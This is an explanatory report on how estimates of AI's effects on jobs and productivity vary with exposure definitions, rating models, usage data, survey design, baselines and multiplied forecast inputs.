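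Each model rated the tasks twice. In one run, it received only the task and a description of the occupation. In the other, it also received news and research passages about AI and survey data on the occupation's working conditions, then had to split the task into parts and base its rating on the part that takes up most of the time. Mouchel and colleagues built their main index from the ratings with this added context and published it in two versions. One is a plain average of the seven models, and the other weights the models so that the scores fit records of Claude use as closely as possible.

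The table gives the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations with a score above 50%.

| Weight on E2 and E3 | Benchmark from 2023 | New index, plain average | New index, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 1 increases the benchmark's count from 5.5 million to 74.1 million, a factor of 13.5, compared with a factor of about 5 between the job estimates of 9% and 47%. Most of the increase comes between weights of 0.25 and 0.75, as occupations with many E2 tasks cross the 50% line. The imaginary job with 20 tasks would cross it at a weight of about 0.64.

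The new index changes less with the weight because its models put fewer tasks in E2 and E3. The same labels can therefore show more or less exposure than the 2023 benchmark ratings, depending on the weight. With a weight of 0, the version fitted to Claude use gives 3.1 million more exposed workers than the benchmark. With the usual 0.5 it gives 6.1 million fewer, and with a weight of 1 it gives 29.1 million fewer.

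Even with the usual weight, the benchmark's figure is 36.2 million people, or 27.7% of workers, compared with 19% in Eloundou and colleagues' headline. The most likely reason is that Mouchel and colleagues use GPT-4's ratings, while the 19% comes from human raters, who put fewer tasks in E2 and E3.

### Why data cannot settle the weight

Mouchel and colleagues argue that no evidence about AI can show which weight is right, because the weight is a judgment about how much a task should count today when the saving depends on tools nobody has built. Two analysts could agree on which tasks a chatbot speeds up now, which ones need new software, and when that software will arrive. They could still choose different weights if one wants to know who needs support this year and the other is planning courses for the next decade.

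Data can help somewhat in choosing the weight once the purpose is fixed. If the aim is to predict where people use AI today, researchers can look for the weight that gives the closest match. Mouchel and colleagues report the correlation between each index and recorded Claude use across occupations. It is highest at a weight of 0.5 for the benchmark, 0 for the plain average, and 0.25 for the fitted version. The best weight therefore differs by index even for this narrow aim, and the differences in correlation are mostly small. A high correlation also shows only that the scores rise and fall with use, so it does not establish whether 5.5 million or 74.1 million is the right number of exposed workers.

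Giving the models added context also changes the count. With the weight held at 0.5, the plain average of the seven models is 69.0 million exposed workers without the added context and 39.0 million with it. Mouchel and colleagues added the passages, the survey data and the instruction to split up tasks together, so they cannot tell which of the three made the difference.

Scores for individual occupations changed even more. Between the benchmark and the fitted index, court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. The share of the lowest-paid fifth of workers in highly exposed occupations dropped from 4.7% to 0.5%, so a retraining programme that relied on the new scores would miss most of them. The new scores are not necessarily better for this purpose, because no panel of people has validated the labels, and the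 news and research passages cover office work much better than physical work.

### When AI models rate the same tasks differently

The choice of weight is part of the definition, but ratings can also differ because raters apply the same definition inconsistently, which is measurement error. Eloundou and colleagues found such error in 2023 when they gave GPT-4 two slightly different wordings of the rubric. With the usual weight, the two sets of ratings agreed 76% of the time. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed 66% of the time.

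Exposure estimates also depend on which AI model rates the tasks. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three newer models apply the 2023 rubric to identical tasks. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6, and agreement fell as low as 57%. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* names the models as ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, and counts the original GPT-4 ratings as a fourth set. Depending on the model, between 14% and 51% of the average job's tasks are exposed. The share of occupations at "high risk" ranges from 3% to 51%, a factor of 17, because the cut-off magnifies differences in scores.

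The range of 14% to 51% has been described in two ways. Northwestern describes it as average exposure, while Yin's opinion piece for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), describes it as the share of occupations with high direct exposure. Northwestern's description is probably correct, because 51 divided by 14 is about 3.6, the ratio that the study's abstract gives for average exposure.

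Not all of the disagreement between models is error. The Financial Times reported that GPT-5 rated tasks as about twice as exposed as GPT-4 had. GPT-4 rated economists as 10% exposed, while GPT-5 rated them just over 50% and Claude 80%. One reason for the increase is that newer models have information about abilities that AI has gained since 2023, so they may be rating a better AI system than the one the rubric describes.

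Claude's and Gemini's ratings also seem to be based on different interpretations of the question. Claude rated chief executives and factory supervisors as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them as barely exposed. Perhaps Claude's rating reflects the schedules and instructions a supervisor writes, and Gemini's reflects the conversations on the factory floor. If so, the two models were rating different tasks, and a more precise description would bring their ratings closer together.

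### Do the ratings change what AI seems to do to employment?

Researchers use exposure scores to test whether AI has already reduced employment. They often use a difference-in-differences method, comparing how employment changed after ChatGPT's release in more and less exposed occupations. Yin and colleagues ran this comparison with each model's ratings. In county-level data, the estimated effect ranged from clearly negative to slightly positive depending on which model had rated the tasks. The positive estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so although the choice of model determines whether researchers find job losses, none of the ratings gives good evidence of job gains.

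In data on individual workers, five of six exposure scores gave the same sign. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (Ogut and Yin, 2026) tested the scores on 8.9 million survey records of US workers from 2015 to 2024. Four scores were language models' ratings, and the fifth was an index by Felten, Raj and Seamans that links progress in AI to the abilities each occupation requires. These five gave negative coefficients for employment after 2022, between −0.197 and −0.262. The sixth, by Webb, measures how far task descriptions overlap with the text of AI patents. Its coefficient was +0.023, which was indistinguishable from zero.

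Before looking at employment, Ogut and Yin checked whether the six scores measure the same thing. A single underlying factor explains most of the variation in the five scores that gave negative coefficients, but Webb's score is almost unrelated to that factor. The sign therefore changes largely because the definitions differ, since Webb's score measures overlap with patents, which is a different quantity from a chatbot's usefulness. The 1.3-fold spread among the other five scores is a better guide to measurement error, although Yin and colleagues found a larger spread of 2.4 in their own individual-level estimates.

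Neither study shows that AI caused the losses. Ogut and Yin found that employment in more and less exposed occupations was already following different trends before 2022, largely because of the pandemic, and they decline to attribute their result to AI. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* similarly argues that most studies linking exposure to employment cannot separate the effects of AI from other changes in the economy.

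Agreement between scores does not prove that they measure exposure to AI. Rai's *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* compares the scores by Felten and colleagues and by Eloundou and colleagues across 773 occupations. The two scores correlate at 0.86 with each other, but they also correlate at 0.85 and 0.70, respectively, with a plain index of how much cognitive ability a job requires. A study that finds weak hiring in "exposed" occupations may therefore have found weak hiring in office work, which could have causes other than AI.

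The definition also affects which workers appear to be at risk. In the ILO brief, Frey and Osborne's scores correlate negatively with wages (−0.56), so low-paid workers look most exposed. Eloundou and colleagues' scores correlate positively (+0.42), so well-paid workers do. One likely reason is that Frey and Osborne scored whether machines of any kind could take over whole occupations, not whether a language model could speed up the work.

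### What records of AI use leave out

Records of AI use seem to avoid these problems because they do not depend on anyone's opinion of what AI could do. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) sorts Claude use by O\*NET task and compares it with GPT-4's ratings from 2023. Tasks in E1 account for 68% of use and tasks in E0 for only 3%. E1 contains about 14% of all tasks, so its share of use is roughly five times its share of tasks. This is fairly good evidence that the rubric identifies tasks where AI is useful.

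The exposure score that Anthropic builds from these records is less independent. According to Mouchel and colleagues, a task scores above zero only if it has at least 100 recorded uses and GPT-4 had already rated it as at least half exposed. A task that GPT-4 had put in E0 would score zero even if people used Claude for it every day. A zero also doesn't show that AI is no help with a task, because workers might use another product or might not have tried AI yet.

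People also use AI for tasks that are rated as unexposed. In the data for the new index, 1,288 tasks have recorded Claude use, and 159 of them are unexposed according to the plain average of the seven models' ratings. Many of these tasks involve some drafting but are mostly other work. A doctor who has Claude polish a referral letter is using AI, but that does not halve the time it takes to treat the patient.

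Claude's users also differ from the workforce as a whole. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of US employment but 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of use by businesses. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment but 0.7% of conversations. Collecting more conversations from the same users would not reduce this selection bias.

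To measure how the source of conversations affects the results, Yin and Ogut rebuilt Anthropic's exposure score ten times, using different releases of the Claude data in some versions and Microsoft Copilot data in others. They kept the rubric, the employment data and the statistical method the same. The estimated effect on employment varied in size by a factor of 1.9. Replacing Claude's consumer conversations with its business use reversed the sign of the estimate in every release, even though both come from one company and similar models.

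The scores were then adjusted so that each occupation had the same weight as in the workforce. Computer and mathematical occupations, for instance, are about nine times as common in consumer conversations as in employment, so their scores were divided by about nine. This made the estimated employment effect 42% smaller with Copilot data and 93% smaller with Claude data, which left the Claude estimate indistinguishable from zero.

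This adjustment corrects for differences in which occupations use AI, but not in which tasks workers use it for. It also cannot account for workers who no longer appear in the records. If a company replaces its copywriters with an automated system, the copywriters stop chatting with Claude at work, and AI's effect on them may look smaller. Yin and Ogut conclude that such records are better at showing where AI helps its current users than where it replaces people.

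### A quarter of firms, half of employees

Surveys can reach people who do not use AI, but their estimates of how common its use is also differ. Lichtenberg reports that the Census Bureau's survey put the share of US establishments using AI at 25.0% in late 2026. Gallup surveyed employees instead, and in August 2026 found that 53% use AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day. Counting everyone who uses AI at least a few times a year gives a figure 3.3 times as high as counting only daily users.

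Counting employees instead of firms gives a higher estimate of AI adoption because large firms are more likely to use AI. For example, if nine firms have ten employees each, another has 910, and only the large firm uses AI, then 10% of firms use AI but 91% of employees work for a firm that does. Workers can also use AI when their firm hasn't adopted it, as Bonney and colleagues note, and workers at a firm that has adopted it may never use it.

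Several surveys from about the same time, around the end of 2025, show how much these choices matter. The 32% in the table comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, and the other figures come from the Federal Reserve (2026).

| Survey | What it measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Employees at firms that use AI | 32% |
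| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| Atlanta Fed, weighted by employment | Employees at firms that use generative AI | 54% |
| Atlanta Fed, weighted by employment | Employees at firms that use any AI | 78% |

The highest figure is 4.3 times the lowest. Weighting firms by employment raises the Census Bureau's figure from 18% to 32%, which accounts for a factor of 1.8. The Atlanta Fed's figure is still 2.4 times the weighted Census figure, although both refer to employees at firms that use AI. According to the trade publication TechInformed, the Federal Reserve's explanations for the differences between the surveys include how the questions are framed, how substantial the use must be to count, what each respondent knows about the company, and a possible wish to appear up to date.

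The wording of a survey question can have a large effect on the measured share of firms using AI. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". It now asks about "any of its business functions", and a supplement covers 15 of these, including marketing and human resources (Grundy and Breaux, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). A restaurant that writes its advertisements with a chatbot could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. The measured share rose from about 10% to 18% around the time of the change (Federal Reserve, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, 2026). Some of that increase may be real growth, but anyone who reads the two figures as a trend will overestimate how fast firms took up AI.

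An employee can use AI without their job changing much. In May 2026, Gallup asked employees in organisations that had implemented AI whether it had transformed how work gets done there, and 14% strongly agreed. About half of all employees work in such organisations, so this is roughly 7% of all employees. A headline about the share of employees "affected by AI" could therefore use 53%, 16% or 7%, all from Gallup's surveys that year.

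## Over what period, and compared with what?

A single forecast of AI's effect on the economy can contain figures that appear to support opposing views. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, estimates that generative AI could substantially affect 40% of current US GDP. It projects that AI will make the economy 1.5% larger by 2035 and 3.7% larger by 2075, adding 0.2 percentage points to growth in 2032, the peak year, and less than 0.04 points a year in the long run.

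The 40% figure describes a possibility and has no date. The 1.5% and 3.7% are cumulative levels, while the 0.2 and 0.04 are yearly rates. All five numbers are consistent, but a reader who sees only "40%" in one article and "0.04" in another would be unlikely to guess that they come from the same model.

### Turning levels into yearly rates

A level effect is how much larger the economy is at a given date than it would have been otherwise. To compare it with a yearly rate, one spreads it over the period:

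yearly rate = (1 + level effect)^(1 / number of years) − 1

A gain of 1.5% over the ten years to 2035 averages about 0.15% a year, while a gain of 3.7% over the 50 years to 2075 averages about 0.07%. The average is lower over the longer period because much of the gain comes early. In Arnon's projection, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to productivity growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and 0.18 in 2030. By the end of the 2030s, the boost falls to about 0.1 points because firms have fewer profitable uses left to adopt. After that, the economy stays larger but grows at almost its old pace.

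The OECD paper *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) projects that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain over ten years. Karger and colleagues compare this range with Penn Wharton's long-run figure of less than 0.04 points and call the gap wide. On those numbers, the OECD's estimates are at least 10 to 32 times as large. But the OECD's range covers the decade in which AI spreads through the economy, while Penn Wharton's long-run figure covers the decades after that. Penn Wharton's figure for the same ten years is 0.15 points.

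The two forecasts also measure different quantities. Penn Wharton's figure is for TFP, and labour productivity usually rises faster because TFP gains also encourage firms to buy new equipment. *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD working paper, uses one model to estimate both, and gives 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year for TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 for labour productivity, about one and a half times as much. The most comparable estimate to Penn Wharton's is therefore the 0.3 to 0.7 points for US TFP in *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025).

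| What the comparison holds fixed | Penn Wharton, points a year | OECD, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Under 0.04 | 0.4 to 1.3 | At least 10 to 32 |
| Ten-year period | 0.15 | 0.4 to 1.3 | 2.7 to 8.7 |
| Ten-year period and TFP | 0.15 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 2 to 4.7 |

Most of the apparent gap disappears, though a factor of two to five is still a real difference between forecasts.

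Converting an annual rate into a total can also mislead. Adding 0.4 to 1.3 points a year for ten years makes an economy about 4% to 14% larger. If the upper rate continued to 2075, the economy would be 91% larger, but Filippucci and colleagues do not forecast this. They assume that adoption follows an S-shaped curve and slows as most firms come to use AI, so the boost to growth should also fade.

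Some claims cannot be converted at all. Goldman Sachs's estimate of 1.5 points a year applies to the ten years after wide adoption, with no starting date. Predictions about jobs are often vaguer. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) quotes the entrepreneur Elon Musk's prediction that, if AI turns out well, "probably none of us will have a job". The prediction has no date, so no employment figure in any year could prove it wrong. The same article reports the 2025 warning by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, which anyone can check in 2030.

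### The technology changes during the forecast

An estimate has to specify which year's AI it covers, as well as which year's economy. Suppose that a chatbot from 2023 could speed up 30% of an accountant's tasks, a system from 2026 could speed up 50%, and one from 2035 will speed up 90%. Three analysts, each studying a different system, would publish figures that differ by up to a factor of three, and all of them could be right. The scores by Eloundou and colleagues apply to the AI of 2023, and the newer index by Mouchel and colleagues applies to the AI of 2026. A forecast for 2035 also has to predict what developers will build.

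Forecasts for the 2030s often rely on task scores based on the AI of 2023. Filippucci and colleagues project adoption to 2034 but take their exposed tasks from Eloundou and colleagues. The projection's slow scenario includes only tasks that a 2023 language model can speed up. The medium and rapid scenarios add what software built on such a model could do. None of the three scenarios includes improvements to the underlying model.

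The scenarios also make it hard to tell how much the technology matters. The highest figure for any G7 country is 0.4 points a year in the slow scenario, about 1 in the medium one and 1.3 in the rapid one. The medium scenario differs from the slow one in two ways. AI has the extra software, and adoption follows the path of computers and the internet instead of electricity. The rapid scenario differs from the medium one only in adoption, which follows the path of mobile phones.

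Arnon allows for some progress by assuming that the average saving in labour costs from using AI rises from 25% to 40% over the coming decades. But the 25% figure comes from studies of tools such as ChatGPT-3.5 and early versions of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and the list of tasks that AI can do still dates from 2023. The projection also leaves out any effect of AI on innovation. It is best understood as an estimate of the gain from steadily better versions of existing tools, so it does not conflict with a forecast that assumes AI will do most office work by 2035. Arnon would disagree with that forecast only if Arnon thinks such AI is unlikely by then. That remains unclear, since Arnon cautions that developments in the technology could change the estimates significantly.

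Karger and colleagues dealt with this problem by describing the technology to their respondents. In their slow scenario for 2030, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses all freelance software engineers. They told respondents that the descriptions covered what AI can do, whether or not anyone has adopted it. If two economists give different growth rates for the same description, they therefore disagree about the economy rather than about what AI can do.

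### More jobs than when, or than what?

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review reports that, ten years later, US regulators have cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, but radiologists are in short supply, partly because the population is ageing.

Demand for radiologists has grown since 2016, but this does not show that AI caused any of that growth. Without AI, the shortage of radiologists might have been worse. An occupation can grow from its size today and still be smaller than it would have been without AI.

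The same distinction applies to GDP. An economy that grows by 2% a year will be 22% larger after ten years. If AI adds Penn Wharton's 1.5%, the economy will be about 24% larger than it is today, but 1.5% larger than it would have been without AI. In forecasts of decline, mixing up these two baselines exaggerates AI's role. For example, when Karger and colleagues' experts predict a large fall in labour force participation after rapid AI progress, they attribute only about half of it to AI.

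Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so researchers have to estimate it. Arnon uses a modelled path. Studies of employment often use workers in less exposed occupations as a comparison group, and their results depend on whether those workers show what would have happened to more exposed workers without AI.

Job counts can also be gross or net. If AI eliminates 90 jobs in a town and leads employers to create 100 others, the gross loss is 90 jobs and the net change is a gain of 10. The 90 people who lost their jobs may not get the new ones. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, expects significant gross disruption over years and probably decades, with falling wages and costly transitions for the workers affected, but only a small net effect on employment. A newspaper could report this forecast as either mass disruption or stable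 employment.

US figures on layoffs and job growth are easy to confuse in this way. Employers attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. In September 2026 employers added a net 29,000 jobs, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). The layoffs are a gross count that ignores any jobs AI created, while the 29,000 is all hires minus everyone who left a job for any reason. The two figures therefore don't show that AI eliminated a sixth of that month's job growth.

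Layoff counts also leave out slower hiring. If 20 of a firm's 100 junior analysts leave in a year and it hires only 10 replacements, it ends up with 90 without laying anyone off.

### A 19% shortfall that barely affects the total

Slower hiring of this kind is at the centre of the best-known dispute about AI and employment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees each month. They divide occupations into fifths by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores, then compare workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths with workers of the same age in the other three.

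| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, more exposed occupations | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, less exposed occupations | +10% |
| All workers aged 22–25 | −2% |
| All workers in the sample | +6% |

Their headline figure is that young workers' employment in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. For every 100 such workers in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026, which is 19% below the 110 there would have been if their occupations had grown as fast as the others. Almost half of that shortfall reflects growth in the less exposed occupations. Without that growth, the same loss of 11 workers would have produced a headline figure of 11%.

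The headline figure was 13% in the first version of the study, from August 2025, and 16% in a later one. About two points of the rise from 13% to 19% come from a change of method, and the other four from a widening gap between the two groups. The earlier figures came from a regression that adjusts for shocks to individual firms, while the 19% is a direct comparison of the groups. By the direct comparison, the shortfall was already 15% in July 2025, the last month of data behind the 13%.

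The Yale Budget Lab's results seem at first to contradict all this. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), the lab reported on 14 October 2026 that it had found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, and that changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival.

Both results can be correct because the group with the shortfall is small. About 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 were in the two most exposed fifths, and this age group makes up less than 10% of the ADP sample. If these workers' employment had grown by 10% instead of falling by 11%, total employment in the sample would have been at most 1.2 points higher (21% of 57% of 10%). The whole sample grew by 6% over the same period, so a difference of that size is hard to separate from ordinary fluctuations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues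 find no widespread job displacement across the economy. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, also found a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers, and inferred a slight effect on overall unemployment.

A relative gap can appear even when total employment doesn't fall. Suppose 100 young people would have worked in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, but ten newcomers from the first group take other jobs instead. The groups then have 90 and 110 members, so the first is 18% smaller than the second, although all 200 people have work. The calculation counts each of the ten newcomers twice, once as missing from the exposed jobs and once as growth in the comparison group.

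Graduates choosing less exposed first jobs may account for part of the 19%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switch between more and less exposed occupations, but a first job doesn't count as a switch. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since total employment fell slightly among workers aged 22 to 25 while it rose in every older group.

### What remains in dispute about young workers

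The Yale and ADP results are largely consistent once their baselines are clear. Researchers still disagree about how large the gap is outside the ADP data and whether AI caused it.

The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used one of these surveys to study June, July and August 2026. Recent graduates' unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also tried a broader definition that includes people who say they want a job but don't count as unemployed. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher under this definition, but it still did not rise significantly.

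Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found instead that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in exposed occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing jobs any faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data are consistent with this, since the gap in their sample comes from reduced hiring. Young people in the most exposed occupations have become less likely to leave their jobs, by at least as much as those in the least exposed occupations.

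Different definitions could explain part of the conflict. Suppose a graduate who would have become an accountant takes a job in a shop. Fairlie and Wu would count this person as employed, while the ADP data would show one fewer accountant. Kaymak ranks occupations by what AI can do, whereas the Yale Budget Lab uses measures of AI use, and the two rankings can differ. Nobody has yet run all these comparisons on the same workers, so it is unclear how much of the conflict would remain.

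The gap also seems to vary between countries. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernaes and Kostøl, 2026) follows private-sector employment in Norway from October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, to February 2026. Employment grew by 0.1% in the most exposed occupations and by 0.3% in the least exposed.

The evidence on whether AI caused the American gap is mixed. Education is the most serious rival explanation. At firms that Brynjolfsson and colleagues could follow from 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 points relative to the least exposed fifth. When they controlled for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the difference fell to 9 points. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Exposed occupations were also on a different trend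 before ChatGPT, as in Ogut and Yin's survey data.

However, controlling for education may remove some of AI's own effect. If AI is best at the textbook knowledge that colleges teach, we would expect it to reduce hiring in occupations with many graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use Claude mainly to automate tasks rather than to support their own work, and that the link weakens with age. A general slump in graduate hiring would not obviously produce that pattern. They still call their results descriptive, not causal.

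The best evidence against AI as the cause comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official employment records. The workers were in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accounting, software development and teaching. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations as in the United States, but it was no larger at workplaces where employers had encouraged chatbot use. Hiring and departures did not differ either, including among young workers. If chatbots were replacing junior staff, one would expect employers who encourage their use to need fewer juniors than other employers.

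This comparison has its own baseline problem, because workers in the other workplaces also used AI. Even where employers offered no encouragement, tools or training, about 40% of workers had used a chatbot at work and roughly 7% used one every day. Where employers offered all three, the shares were 93% and 28%. The study therefore compares workplaces where AI use was higher with workplaces where it was lower. It could also miss effects that reach every firm. An employer without chatbots might hire fewer juniors because it expects to need fewer soon, or because it is losing customers to a competitor that uses AI.

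Such effects would have to be about equally strong at both kinds of workplace to hide the difference completely, which seems unlikely. So something other than chatbots was probably the main cause of the decline in Denmark up to 2024. But the Danish records end in December 2024, and the American shortfall grew from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026. To find out whether AI caused that growth, researchers would need a similar comparison of American employers, using data from those months.

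## How do small differences multiply in growth forecasts?

A forecast of economic growth combines several of the quantities discussed so far, such as exposure, profitability and cost savings, usually by multiplying them. Acemoglu forecasts a 0.66% gain in total factor productivity over ten years, while Aghion and Bunel forecast 6.8%. Both use the same formula, and none of its four inputs differs by more than a factor of three, but multiplying them produces a tenfold difference. For example, if four inputs are each 78% higher, the result is ten times as high.

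### Four numbers multiplied together

The formula is:

TFP gain = *e* × *p* × *c* × *s*

Here *e* is the share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI, and *p* is the share of those tasks for which AI would be profitable. For these tasks, *c* is the average saving in labour costs and *s* is labour's share of the value they produce.

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs used by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel. With Acemoglu's inputs, exposed tasks account for $200 of every $1,000 of GDP, and AI is profitable for 23% of that, or $46. Labour makes up 53.5% of the $46, about $24.60, and AI saves 27% of this labour cost, which comes to $6.64 per $1,000, or 0.66%. With Aghion and Bunel's inputs, exposed tasks account for $600, and AI is profitable for half of that, or $300. Labour makes up 57% of the $300, or $171, and AI saves 40% of this labour cost,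 which comes to $68.40 per $1,000, or 6.8%.

Hulten's theorem, from 1978, justifies the multiplication. When a task becomes cheaper, economy-wide productivity rises by roughly the cost reduction times the task's share of GDP. If bookkeeping makes up 5% of GDP and becomes 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with about 1% fewer resources.

The theorem assumes that the economy is efficient, that it has constant returns to scale (twice the inputs give twice the output) and that the change is small. Monopolies violate the efficiency assumption because a task's price no longer reflects what it costs to do. Large changes violate the last assumption because they alter each task's share of spending. Once bookkeeping is nearly free, for example, it may make up far less than 5% of spending, so making it even cheaper would benefit the economy little. *Miracle or Myth?* tries to account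 for such shifts by combining the estimates for individual tasks in a model of many sectors that buy from one another.

### Splitting the tenfold gap

When the inputs are changed one at a time, how much each contributes to the gap between 0.66% and 6.8% depends on the order. Raising exposure from 20% to 60% first increases the forecast from 0.66% to 2.0%, or by 1.3 percentage points. Raising it last increases the forecast from 2.3% to 6.8%, or by about 4.6 points.

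The order does not matter on a log scale, because the logarithm of the overall ratio is the sum of the logarithms of the four separate ratios. Each input therefore accounts for a fixed share of the gap.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Share of the gap | Main source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP share of exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% | Definition of exposure |
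| Share profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% | Guess about future costs |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% | Choice of experiments |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% | Probably a revised draft |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 | 100% | |

On this scale, the definition of exposure accounts for almost half of the gap. If Aghion and Bunel had used 20% for exposure and kept their other inputs, their forecast would have been 2.3%, or 3.4 times Acemoglu's.

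### Where the inputs come from

Acemoglu's 20% for exposure comes from Eloundou and colleagues' halving test. The 60% comes from a 2023 study by Pizzinelli and colleagues, which looks at the abilities an occupation requires instead of its tasks. An occupation can rely heavily on abilities that AI has, such as reading comprehension, even if AI would not halve the time for most of its tasks. Aghion and Bunel also cite a third study, which is task-based and gives 18.5% for advanced countries, so the ability-based figure is about three times as high as either task-based one. The 60% is also not a share of GDP, but Aghion and Bunel assume that the GDP share is similar, which holds if exposed tasks are not concentrated in a few sectors.

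Both forecasts base their profitability estimates on a single study by Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. It found that US firms would profit from automating 23% of the relevant tasks at current costs. Acemoglu uses this figure for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel argue that costs will fall, so they use the study's projection for ten years ahead. The profitable share rises to about 50% if computing costs fall by 22% a year, as they recently have, and to about 80% if they fall by 50% a year.

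The 23% is therefore a measurement, while the 50% is a guess about the future. But using the 23% in a ten-year forecast assumes that costs will stay the same, which is also a guess, and a less plausible one. Neither figure is about language models, for which the profitable share could be quite different.

Both forecasts take their cost savings from experiments, but they differ in which experiments they include and how long they allow people to get used to the tool. Aghion and Bunel average three results, 56% for programmers, 40% for analysts and 25% for customer service staff, and get 40%. Acemoglu leaves out the programmers because their task was very narrowly defined. Acemoglu's 27% matches the average of the 40% for analysts and the 14% that customer service staff gained in their first month with the AI assistant.

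Aghion and Bunel also treat a productivity gain as an equally large cost saving. But a worker who produces 40% more per hour needs only 29% less time for each unit, because 1 divided by 1.4 is 0.71. If the 40% is extra output per hour, the cost saving is therefore 29%, and the forecast falls from 6.8% to 4.9%. The forecast stays at 6.8% if the 40% is a reduction in time.

The difference in the labour share probably comes from different versions of Acemoglu's paper, not from a disagreement. Aghion and Bunel write that they kept the 57% from his 2024 paper. With that share, Acemoglu's other inputs give 0.71%, in line with the "around 0.7%" that they report for the paper. With 53.5%, the same inputs give the 0.66% in the published version.

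These inputs also depend on one another, although multiplying them treats them as independent. Under Eloundou and colleagues' test, a task counts as exposed only if AI could cut the time it takes by at least half, yet Acemoglu combines this measure with an average saving of 27%. With a saving of 50%, the forecast would almost double to 1.2%. The 27% may still be more realistic, because it was measured in experiments, while the exposure scores are judgments of what AI could do.

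Aghion and Bunel combine the broadest definition of exposure with the higher average saving, 40%, which is harder to defend. A broader definition includes more tasks on which AI helps only a little, so the average saving would probably be lower. With a saving of 27%, their forecast would be 4.6%.

Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 percentage points a year when they set every input to the lowest value they consider plausible, and 1.24 when they set every input to the highest. They get their headline estimate of 0.68, which they call a median, by multiplying together one chosen value for each input. It is about ten times the lowest estimate and a little over half the highest.

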